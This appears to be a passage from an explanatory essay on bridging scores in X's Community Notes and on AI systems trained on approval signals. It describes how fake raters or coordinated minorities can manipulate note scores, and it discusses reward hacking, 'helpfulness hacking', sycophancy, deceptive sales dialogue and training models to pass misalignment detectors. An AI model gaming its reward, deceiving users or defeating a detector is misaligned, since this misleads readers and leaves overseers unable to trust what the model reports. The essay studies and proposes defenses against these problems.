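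Selvam and colleagues calculated how many notes an attacker could push over the publication threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. They used real notes less than two weeks old.

| Notes with a starting score below | Fake raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Fake raters between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 ("not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
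| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% is based on more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. With the positions they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be put on display this easily, so the attack works best on mediocre notes. An attacker can also use it in reverse to take down a note already on display.

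One note costs about $30. That covers ten accounts with verified phone numbers at roughly $3 each per month, and casting the ratings takes a couple of minutes.

A "not helpful" rating can also occasionally raise a note's score. Suppose all the raters so far have a factor of −0.5 and rate a note as helpful, and then someone with a factor of −1 rates it as not helpful. The fitted line now rises from a rating of 0 at −1 to a rating of 1 at −0.5. Extending it to a factor of 0 gives an intercept of 2, although no rating can be higher than 1. Regularization makes the real effect much smaller, and an attacker would rarely benefit from it. But the example shows that the score can depend heavily on extrapolation when all the raters come from one side.

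### The defenses X added

X already had several safeguards around the formula. It looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way, and can drop their ratings. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, which makes it harder to reuse the same accounts on many notes. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but this does little to stop an attacker who has prepared accounts on both sides.

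The researchers' own proposal relies on the fact that attackers must choose which notes to rate. X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker cannot decide whom X will ask. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost per note from $30 to about $3,000. That would deter a prankster but probably not a government or a large company.

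Honest raters provide some protection too. Once a note appears under a popular post, many more people see and rate it, and their ratings can get a bad note removed, though it may have misled many readers by then.

Publishing the code and data helps attackers train their prediction model, but it also let researchers find these weaknesses. Meta and TikTok have published neither their algorithms nor their ratings, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Outsiders therefore can't run the same tests on those platforms.

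### How a minority of raters can suppress good notes

Raters can keep good notes off the site without building false rating histories. In another set of simulations, Truong and colleagues added "bad raters" who behaved normally until they came across a note good enough to publish, then rated it unhelpful.

When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes altogether. X's code normally removes raters who disagree with its final decisions more than a third of the time. This filter worked while bad raters were rare, but at about 12% they had enough influence to change the decisions themselves, so they no longer disagreed with them often enough to be removed.

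A group can also suppress only the notes that hurt its side. In the basic simulation, when about 20% of raters targeted notes with one political leaning, all the helpful notes with that leaning disappeared and the others were almost unaffected. With more polarized raters, or with raters who mostly chose notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

This attack needs a sizeable share of all raters, whereas the fake-account attack changes one note's score with a handful of ratings. X's data from June 2025 contain about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be around 58,000 people. That is a lot for a secret operation, but a political movement could reach that number without a central plan if its members marked down notes they disliked.

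A platform could detect such a campaign by watching for a drop in the share of targeted notes that the algorithm publishes, which fell from about 20% to 1% in the simulation. It would need a reliable way to tell which side a note favors, but the algorithm's own estimates of this become less accurate during an attack. Truong and colleagues suggest checking them against an outside source. They also found that the system was hardest to manipulate when people rated notes without regard to political leaning, which is a reason for platforms to choose some of the notes that each person rates.

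### Agreement is not the same as truth

A post could get a high bridging score by appealing to a mistake that opposing camps share. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of people on the left and the right who hold the same prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Wojcik and colleagues likewise point out that raters may approve of a misleading note because it fits what they already believe, and reject a well-sourced one because it sounds combative.

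Defenders of bridging reply that someone has to decide which corrections to display, and the alternatives have problems too. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought that fact-checkers favor one side. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging leaves the decision to a platform's users collectively, which reduces the risk that a company or government will decide in its own interest. There is also some evidence that crowds get the facts right. *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging* cites research in which collective judgments matched those of expert fact-checkers on topics from COVID-19 to politics.

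This is a good defense of using bridging for fact-checks, where each note addresses a particular claim and usually links to a source that raters can open. It is weaker for a post or an answer that gives no sources. Even for notes, researchers have to keep checking the match with experts, because nothing in the formula measures accuracy.

A related objection is that a minority may be right. Suppose an accurate note embarrasses the large camp in the earlier example, so only 10% of that camp rate it as helpful, while everyone in the small camp does. Its intercept is 0.55, well below note B's 0.8. A popularity rule would score it much lower, at its raw approval of 19%. Bridging therefore gives a small camp more influence than a simple vote does, but mostly to block other notes. To get its own note displayed, the small camp still has to win over some of its opponents.

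Experts may benefit even less. If 1% of raters are virologists, split evenly between the two camps, the formula cannot give their ratings on a note about vaccines extra weight. They can affect the result only by persuading others or writing a note that others find convincing.

Critics also worry that bridging could hinder political causes. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, objected to an early version of Ovadya's proposal because movements for social change often begin with demands that most people find divisive, and a feed that favored broad approval could hide them. Ovadya accepts that heavy-handed bridging might hamper activism, and suggests letting randomly selected panels of citizens decide how much weight platforms give to bridging. The danger is greater in a feed than in Community Notes, which adds context to a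 post without hiding it.

Finally, the formula measures disagreement on a single scale, which usually corresponds to left and right. Suppose 90% of young raters but only 20% of old ones find a note on pensions helpful. If each political camp is 80% young, 76% of each will approve. The line is flat and the intercept is 0.76, so the note appears to have broad agreement even though four in five older raters don't find it helpful. Truong and colleagues mention race, gender, age and social class as divisions that a single scale may not capture.

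Selvam and colleagues reply that more scales could make matters worse, because the algorithm might use an extra scale to separate people who like jokes from people who don't, and then reward notes for bridging that divide. They say one scale works well in practice because it captures the main political conflict. That is reasonable when the dispute is partisan, but a note on pensions may divide raters by age instead. A platform could ask a sample of raters their age and check whether both younger and older raters approve of the note.

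## Does a bridging score stay reliable when a model writes to earn it?

X has let AI models propose Community Notes since September 2025, but human ratings still decide which notes appear. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes, according to the news site Indicator. Raters on both the left and the right tend to like AI notes. But the main studies of these notes measure approval rather than accuracy, and a model that learns to please every side can do so through polished writing as well as accurate facts.

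### Using the score as a reward

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF), a variant of RLHF in which the reward comes from a divided community instead of a small group of paid raters. A model drafts a note, and a reward model predicts how several types of rater would judge it. A program uses those predictions to calculate the note intercept, X's bridging score. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to write notes with high intercepts.

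The table shows three possible drafts of the same post, with illustrative numbers. As in the earlier two-camp example, the intercept is the average of the camps' approval.

| Draft | Predicted approval, left | Predicted approval, right | Expected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that also blames one party | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Specific correction with a source | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mild remark that the full picture is more complicated, with a link | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

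The reward keeps the first draft from winning, as its designers want, although that draft would win if only the left were rating. But the mild remark beats the specific correction because it contains nothing to object to. Li and colleagues expect a model trained only on this score to settle quickly into such a bland style. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach the subject from a different angle, with human-written notes as examples.

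Li and colleagues' other main worry is "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong. A bonus for novelty doesn't prevent this, because a false note can be original. They suggest giving raters AI assistants. One would attack the note, looking for misused sources and contrary evidence, another would defend it, and a person would decide between them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these assistants can make mistakes too.

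Keeping human raters in charge of what appears gives some protection against drafts that exploit errors in the reward model's predictions, because raters will probably dislike those drafts and X then won't display them. It gives much less protection against drafts that raters like but shouldn't.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on the predicted intercept, so it isn't known how serious either problem would be. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) isn't such an experiment, though its method is also called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. That method trains models to predict which of two papers has more citations and to propose research ideas that would do well by that standard. A citation count isn't a bridging score, because it can be very high for a paper that one school of thought cites constantly and its rivals ignore.

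### Prompting a model, choosing its drafts and training it

Methods for steering a model toward a high bridging score vary widely in strength. The weakest is to prompt the model for a good note. The system in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a model a post about health and source material, and tells it to be specific, objective and verifiable. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on Community Notes, reports that this system's notes were more accurate and balanced than human ones. The health-note writer in *Better with Experience* (2026) also retrieves memories of earlier corrections, which guide its searches and how it frames a note.

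Developers can also have the model write several drafts and use predicted ratings to choose one, an approach that predates AI-written Community Notes. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues (2022) collected people's opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter model drafted consensus statements, a reward model predicted how much each person in a group would like each draft, and the system picked the draft with the highest predicted appeal to the group. More than 70% of the time, participants preferred its statements to those of a model that was only prompted. Choosing among drafts helped, since the system also beat a fine-tuned version that skipped the ranking.

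Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) added a round of criticism and revision in the Habermas Machine. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the participants' own views moved closer together.

Supernotes (2024) applied the method to fact-checking. A model reads the existing notes on a post and writes several new ones, and a second model estimates how likely a simulated jury of diverse raters is to find each one helpful. The review reports that raters found the highest-scoring notes significantly more helpful than the best human-written ones.

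But approval is better evidence of success for a consensus statement than for a fact-check. A consensus statement succeeds if the members of the group think it represents them, and they are the best judges of that, whereas people who rate a fact-check may not know whether it is true.

### A field test on X

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used one model to search the web and X for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, write it. They did not train either model on ratings, but they checked each draft with ClaimOpinion, a small public model from X that predicts from past ratings whether people will find a note helpful. The test therefore involved a little selection as well as prompting.

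The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. Together the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Li and Bakker sorted the raters by viewpoint, which X's formula infers from their past ratings.

| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
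| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups of raters preferred the AI notes, but the lead was only about half as large among right-leaning raters as among the other two groups. The lead also shrank toward both extremes, and in Li and Bakker's statistical model it disappears for raters with a factor above about 0.55 on the right or below about −1.0 on the left.

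Raters praised AI notes for good sources and neutral language more often than human notes, but they complained more often that an AI note wasn't needed. On posts with both kinds of note, raters gave this reason in 36.6% of unfavorable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes corrected jokes, satire and personal opinions as if they were factual claims.

Despite the better ratings, X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. It rated 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human notes "not helpful". Much of the gap in display rates may come from timing. X shows a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, while people can write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, and the human notes 51. When a note has few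 ratings, the regularization in X's formula keeps its score low, however good the note is.

Li and Bakker tried several ways of making the comparison fairer.

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| AI and human notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Both adjustments have limits. Displayed notes attract more ratings, so requiring 30 ratings partly selects notes that had already succeeded, and only 405 notes met the one-hour condition. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. But when they compared X's own scores for AI and human notes on the same post, giving each post equal weight, the AI note scored higher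 only 46.4% of the time. Together, these results suggest that AI and human notes bridge about equally well on the same posts, and that raters reject the AI notes less often.

### A larger count with a different answer

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports much more favorable results. The think tank analyzed all 423,915 notes in X's data from September 2025 to March 2026. 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones, and it rated 2.3% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human ones "not helpful."

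The comparison doesn't pair human and AI notes on the same posts, which could explain the AI writers' whole lead. AI writers choose from posts that users have flagged, whereas people can write about any post, including obscure ones that few raters will see. In Li and Bakker's test, where people and the AI writer covered the same posts, X displayed 18.0% of the human notes. That is twice the human average in R Street's data and equal to its figure for AI. People seem to do as well as AI writers when they write about the kind of post AI writers get.

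R Street's preferred measure counts only notes that reached a final verdict. Of those, X judged 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. The restriction is meant to leave out notes with too few ratings, but it also leaves out notes that X blocked because their support came mostly from one side, which a measure of bridging should count as failures.

Neither study checked independently whether the notes were true. Li and Bakker looked up the reputation of the websites that the notes cited. On a scale from 0 to 5, the AI notes' sources were slightly more reliable, scoring 3.48 against 3.21 for the human notes. But a note can misreport a good source, and the website ratings covered only 58% of the AI writer's links and 38% of the human writers' links. Raters who disliked a note marked it as incorrect about equally often whether an AI or a human wrote it.

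R Street found that the rejected AI notes it sampled were often accurate but missed the point of the post. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found some that were plainly false. One stated that a news clip of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. A note from another bot seemed not to reflect that Donald Trump was president again, and raters kept it off the site too.

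These cases show that raters can catch errors, especially ones that conflict with common knowledge, but they aren't enough to estimate how many errors raters miss. That would require checking each note in a random sample of displayed AI notes against the evidence.

### A writer that learns from past ratings

X's own system comes closest to RLCF. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Writer, which they built at SpaceXAI, the company that develops Grok and runs Community Notes. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. The paper doesn't disclose the reward, so CN Grok may have learned from the note intercept, from whether X displayed a note, or from something else.

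The Community Writer also discards most of its drafts. Each writing model produces up to three notes for a post, and ClaimOpinion picks the best. Another Grok model, trained to predict whether X will display a note, rejects the weak ones, and further filters check for repeats of recent mistakes and for sources that don't match the post's pictures or video. In the largest feed of flagged posts, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in four weeks of June 2026 and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. X displayed a note on 946 of those 8,981 posts.

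If early ratings are bad, another model deletes the note, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but many failed notes never receive the status "not helpful" as a result, so counting only the notes with that status understates how often the writer fails.

The system does well on the measure it was built for. The Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those on display, while using 22% of all ratings. But Miller and colleagues report no separate results for CN Grok, so it's impossible to tell what the training added, and they didn't audit the notes for accuracy. They cite a study by Allen and colleagues (2024) in which 97% of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Those notes were written before X admitted AI writers, when few people could optimize a note against the formula. The result is a correlation from data collected before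 models were trained on the score, like the 0.95 that Meta measured before it trained a chatbot to earn hearts.

X's rules push other developers in the same direction even if they never train a model. An AI writer's daily note limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and one of 20% allows 500. A developer whose new prompt raises the hit rate from 10% to 20% can write ten times as many notes, whether raters like the notes for their accuracy or for their tone.

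The Community Writer produces so many notes that it also shapes the data later versions learn from. If it writes half of the notes on display, a model trained on what people found helpful largely learns the Community Writer's own style. Human writers could supply more variety, but Li and colleagues feared that AI notes would discourage them. The number of notes on display each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, everyone else had roughly a tenth fewer notes on display than a year earlier. R Street found no fall in the number of notes people proposed up to March 2026, so any decline in proposals would be recent.

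Raters can also tell a model what to change. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. In Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, described this as "continuous learning from community feedback".

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analyzed 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts from the first three months. The bridging score rose on average between the first version and the last. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because X replaces low-scoring versions soonest, and a version that scored low by chance will usually be followed by a higher score even if the text is no better. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status,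 compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. But the collaborative notes had a median of five raters, so the low figure is weak evidence of their quality.

### What every side likes

A bridging score removes the advantage of taking sides, but leaves every other way of pleasing people intact. Split a camp's approval of a note into three parts. Let $v$ be the approval the note earns by informing people, $s$ the approval it earns from anything that both camps like for other reasons, such as smooth prose, and $d$ the effect of its slant, which helps with one camp and hurts with the other. Then

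$$\text{left} = v + s + d \qquad\quad \text{right} = v + s - d \qquad\quad \text{intercept} = \frac{\text{left} + \text{right}}{2} = v + s$$

The intercept still includes the shared bias after the slant cancels out. A dry, accurate note with $v = 0.6$ and $s = 0$ gets 0.6, while a polished but false one with $v = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$ gets 0.7. Fine-tuning can turn this small gap into a large change in behavior. If the model initially writes the false note once in 1,000 drafts and the accurate one otherwise, training on the intercept at $\beta = 0.02$ multiplies the odds of the false note by $e^{0.1/0.02}$, or about 148, and raises its share to 13%.

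Bridging does better than this when a falsehood hurts one side. Raters on that side have a reason to open the sources and look for the mistake, so $s$ will be small. Errors are more likely to survive if they hurt neither side, or if checking them takes more work than a volunteer will do. Li and colleagues expect hard-to-check errors to become more common as models get better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim.

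Some evidence suggests that presentation affects the score. De and colleagues looked at 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion. Revisions that adopted a suggestion about formatting gained 0.081 more than others, and those that adopted a challenge to a claim gained 0.085 more. Including checkable evidence with the suggestions made no clear difference. These are correlations in a small sample, and clear formatting does help readers, but a model that learned from them would learn to improve its formatting as much as its factual accuracy.

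Li and Bakker's data are more reassuring. Their AI notes were longer than human ones and harder to read, cited more links and used less toxic language. Adjusting for these differences and for emotional tone reduced the AI notes' lead among centrist raters only from 0.104 to 0.088, on a scale where a helpful rating counts as 1. Most of the lead therefore came from something else, which could be better information or persuasiveness that these measures don't capture.

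Flattery is a smaller problem in Community Notes than it would be in a chatbot, because a note is about someone else's post, not the person rating it. A chatbot replies directly to its rater, and people of all political views probably enjoy hearing that they have asked a perceptive question or handled a quarrel well. Participants in the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies as better in quality. Bridging would remove this advantage only if one camp disliked flattery much more than the other.

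### Can anyone score a private conversation?

A note on X effectively needs at least ten ratings before it can appear, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader. If that reader is a strong partisan with a factor of 1 and unexpectedly approves of the answer, the formula with X's weights would attribute about 81% of that approval to shared viewpoint and 16% to the answer itself. The company would learn almost nothing about whether anyone on the other side would have approved.

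A company could pool the ratings of everyone who asks a chatbot similar questions about, say, climate policy, but this fails if the chatbot adapts its answers to the user, as the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to do with politics. For example, it might write a left-wing answer for left-wing users and a right-wing answer for right-wing ones, with each answer pleasing 90% of its own audience but only 30% of the other. The pooled ratings would show 90% approval from both camps, which looks like perfect bridging. If both camps rated both answers, each answer would get an intercept of 0.6.

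Public writing has to please both camps with the same words. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says the people who run Community Notes consider its ratings very useful for training Grok. Tang's example is environmental issues, where one side talks about climate justice and the other about the biblical duty to care for creation. Tang says Grok could learn to write something that appeals to both. A private chatbot doesn't need such wording, because it can talk about climate justice with one user and care for creation with another. That may be harmless, or even considerate, if the facts stay the same, but the ratings would look just as good if the facts changed too.

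A company could avoid this by showing the same answer to people with opposing views. It could write typical questions or ask users to donate conversations, collect ratings of the answers from a mixed panel, and train a reward model to predict those ratings. The reward model could then score private answers without anyone reading them. This is RLCF with a panel in place of X's volunteers. But the panel members would not know what the user had revealed about themselves over months of use, which may determine whether an answer is good or manipulative. Unlike on X, no human raters would check the finished answer before the user saw it.

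When a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend, a bridging score should depend on whether the friend would approve as well as the user, whatever the politics of either. A reward model could estimate whether the friend would also find the advice fair, which would penalize a reply that simply took the user's side. But the estimate would depend on the user's account, which may leave out the friend's best argument.

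Most requests have no opposing sides. People who want help with a spreadsheet or a cover letter don't divide into camps over the answer, so the note factor is close to zero and the intercept is average approval. For these conversations, a bridging score protects against flattery no better than a thumbs-up does.

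## How can these signals be used so that they are harder to exploit?

A flawed signal can still be useful if a company doesn't train a model to get the highest possible score on it. The harm from its flaws depends largely on how hard the company selects for high scores and what else it considers.

### Four uses of a signal

A company that surveys its chatbot's users can use their answers in four ways, listed from the weakest selection pressure to the strongest. The last column gives the largest factor by which each use could multiply the frequency of a bad behavior that happens to score well. The numbers of candidates are illustrative.

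| Use | What the company does | Largest increase in the bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Measures a finished model, and never uses the result to change or choose one | none |
| Gate on releases | Releases the best-scoring of 5 candidate models | 5 times |
| Filter on training samples | Trains the model to imitate the best-scoring of 16 answers | 16 times per round |
| Direct reward | Fine-tunes the model to maximize the signal | no fixed limit (the odds rose about 3,000-fold in the earlier example at β = 0.25) |

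Using a signal only to filter training samples limits its influence, but repeated filtering strengthens it. Meta's chat characters learn from users' reactions only through such a filter, whereas Meta AI's repeated filtering made heart reactions a direct reward in practice. When a signal is used as a check before release, someone also needs the power to block the release. OpenAI gave good user data more weight than expert testers' doubts when it released the sycophantic update.

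### Why a test can work as an audit and fail as a reward

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains the difference with an example. Only one in ten of a developer's training ideas produces a model with the intended values. A test passes 90% of the good models and fails 90% of the bad ones. If the developer tries 100 ideas and tests each model after training, 9 of the 10 good models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 bad ones. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being good, up from 10%.

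Now the developer makes passing the test part of the reward. The post assumes that a small change can turn any bad model that fails into a bad model that passes. Training will produce that change, so almost every model passes. The chance that a passing model is good then falls back to about 10%, even though the test is still as accurate as before on models trained without it in the reward.

The 50% figure holds only if developers make each attempt without using the results of earlier ones. In practice, they adjust a model that failed and test it again, which makes the test a target even though nobody trains on it. If this raises the share of bad models that pass from 10% to 50%, then 45 bad models pass alongside the 9 good ones, and a model that passes has a one-in-six chance of being good.

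The top scorer's result also overstates how good it is, because the winner of many comparisons is usually partly lucky. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a remedy from online experiments: pick the winner with one part of the data and measure its effect with another. For a chatbot, this would mean setting aside some users and questions when choosing between models, then measuring the winner on them.

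A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of good behavior, so developers can't avoid training on some of them and have to decide which to hold back from training. Delayed judgments of regret are a natural choice to hold back, because they are too scarce to train on easily and annotators can't supply them.

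Holding back a weak test won't help much. If only 1% of models are good and they are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

### Checking the answers that training will look for

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a common arrangement in which a language model scores answers in place of an expert. Developers usually compare this judge with experts on a sample of answers from the model before training, correct the judge, and then train on its scores. This audit fails when the judge overrates a few rare answers that the sample doesn't contain.

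Their alternative, envelope sampling, has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Draw answers from the copy, favoring its rarer ones.
3. Have experts label these answers, and correct the judge.
4. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

Suppose the judge overrates 100 bad answers that together make up 0.1% of what the original model writes. A sample of 10,000 ordinary answers would contain only about 10 of the 100. In the paper's simplified model, about 1,500 envelope samples are enough to contain all 100 with 95% probability, if training pushes hard enough to expose the judge's errors.

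The researchers also tested the method on drafting clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task. Correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary answers did not. The method assumes that the judge is not too far from the truth, and Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that developers typically can't verify this. It also needs experts who can recognize a bad answer, but experts may not be able to recognize bad advice about someone's marriage.

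*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for exploits during training. A language model periodically reads the chatbot's answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor, and a judge applies these penalties to every answer. In counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue longer and gave better results. However, the penalties cover only what the language model notices, and bad advice that sounds plausible is harder to notice than a verbal tic.

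### Combining signals

Companies often combine signals in a weighted sum, so a large gain on one signal can offset a loss on another. Suppose a chatbot is advising someone who has quarreled with a friend. One model predicts whether the user will approve of each answer now, and another predicts whether they will still think it was good advice in a month.

| Answer | Approval now | Approval in a month | Average | Minimum | Approval now, if approval in a month is at least 0.6 |
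|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.95 | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.45 | ruled out |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.65** | **0.65** |
| Blunt | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The flattering answer has the highest average score. No weighting of the two scores puts the balanced answer first, because the flattering answer beats it whenever immediate approval has a weight above 0.4, and the blunt answer beats it whenever that weight is below about 0.42. Ranking answers by the lower of their two scores puts the balanced answer first, and so does excluding any answer that scores below 0.6 on approval in a month. Meta AI's reward was a weighted sum, so a gain in hearts could make up for a loss in helpfulness.

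These rules also have problems. Taking the minimum of two scores makes sense only if they are on comparable scales, and it's hard to say what survey score is equivalent to a 20% chance of returning. With a constraint, someone has to choose the threshold, and training will favor answers that score just above it, including some that do so only because of a prediction error. Neither rule helps if both signals share a flaw. For example, thumbs-ups and surveys at the end of a conversation both reward flattery, so an answer may score well on both simply because it is flattering.

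A model can also satisfy several requirements at once with empty, neutral answers. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) combines one reward for not giving in to pressure with another for staying faithful to the evidence. Such answers could satisfy both, so the method also detects hedging and penalizes agreement with the opinion the model is being pressured to adopt.

### Penalizing influence on users

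A company could also penalize a system for changing its users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this before releasing a recommender. A model trained on records of what users saw and chose estimates each user's preferences and predicts how a new recommender would change them.

The researchers then compare the predicted change with two "safe" alternatives. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they drift as they would if recommendations were random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The training objective adds up three valuations of each item the user picks:

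$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\hat r_t(u_t) + \hat r_t(u_0) + \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})\,\right]$$

Here $\hat r_t(u)$ is the value of the item chosen at step $t$ to someone with preferences $u$. The three sets of preferences are the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. For example, suppose a system has converted Bob to conspiracy theories. He now rates the next conspiracy video at +100, but under his initial preferences its value is −100. If random recommendations would have left him a skeptic, its value under the third set is also −100. The total is then −100, so the system no longer gains by converting him.

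The table shows the results in simulation for a recommender trained to maximize its total reward over many steps.

| Whose preferences judge the items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, users were highly engaged with items they would previously have found worthless. The penalty largely fixed this, though the sum was bound to rise somewhat because the system trained on it. Engagement fell by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight loss, though few companies would agree.

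The researchers assumed a formula for the simulated users' tastes and set up the simulation so that shifting those tastes would raise engagement. When they replaced the true formula with a model learned from data, the penalized recommender still did far better, with a true score of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalized one. But the learned model, which was supposed to catch systems like the unpenalized recommender, scored it at 7.17, more than twice its true value.

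The penalty also discourages good changes. A child's growing love of piano lessons would count as a departure from initial preferences, and the researchers accept that their method will penalize some harmless systems. Applying it to a chatbot is also a problem because random advice is a poor guide to how someone would have developed without the chatbot.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models, but penalizes false beliefs instead of changed tastes. In one setting, a chatbot seller tries to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. Suppose the house has no garage, but the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. A seller who raises this to 90% and a seller who lowers it to 10% both move the buyer's belief by 0.4. A penalty on any change would treat them alike,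 so the researchers measure how much further from the truth the buyer ends up, which gives the dishonest seller a score of +0.4 and the honest one −0.4.

They trained small Llama models on the house conversations and compared them with the developer's standard instruction-tuned version. Both measures are averages over many conversations, and a lower belief error is better.

| Model | Success at the task | Belief error |
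|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to reduce belief error | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced belief error the most, but success fell by about a quarter. Some loss is reasonable, because an honest seller should persuade fewer people to visit a house that doesn't suit them. The gentler method achieved more than half of the reduction in belief error with almost no loss of success. Both methods depend on a complete list of the house's true features. Having that kind of list also makes hindsight simulation easy for shopping.

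There is no such list for emotional dependence. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (Manir and Oates, 2026) reranks a supportive chatbot's candidate answers with a formula that rewards helpfulness and support for the user's autonomy and penalizes dependence and coercion. The system scored 0.07 higher on this formula than a model trained with preference optimization, but it should score well because it uses the same formula to select its answers.

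### Written principles instead of users' approval

If a company scores a chatbot's answers against written principles, the chatbot earns no reward merely for pleasing the user. Anthropic published such principles for its chatbot, Claude, in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should not flatter people, or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. It should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it, while also showing that it cares whether the person has other sources of support.

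Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. Such a ranking can put an answer first even if most users would have given it a thumbs-down.

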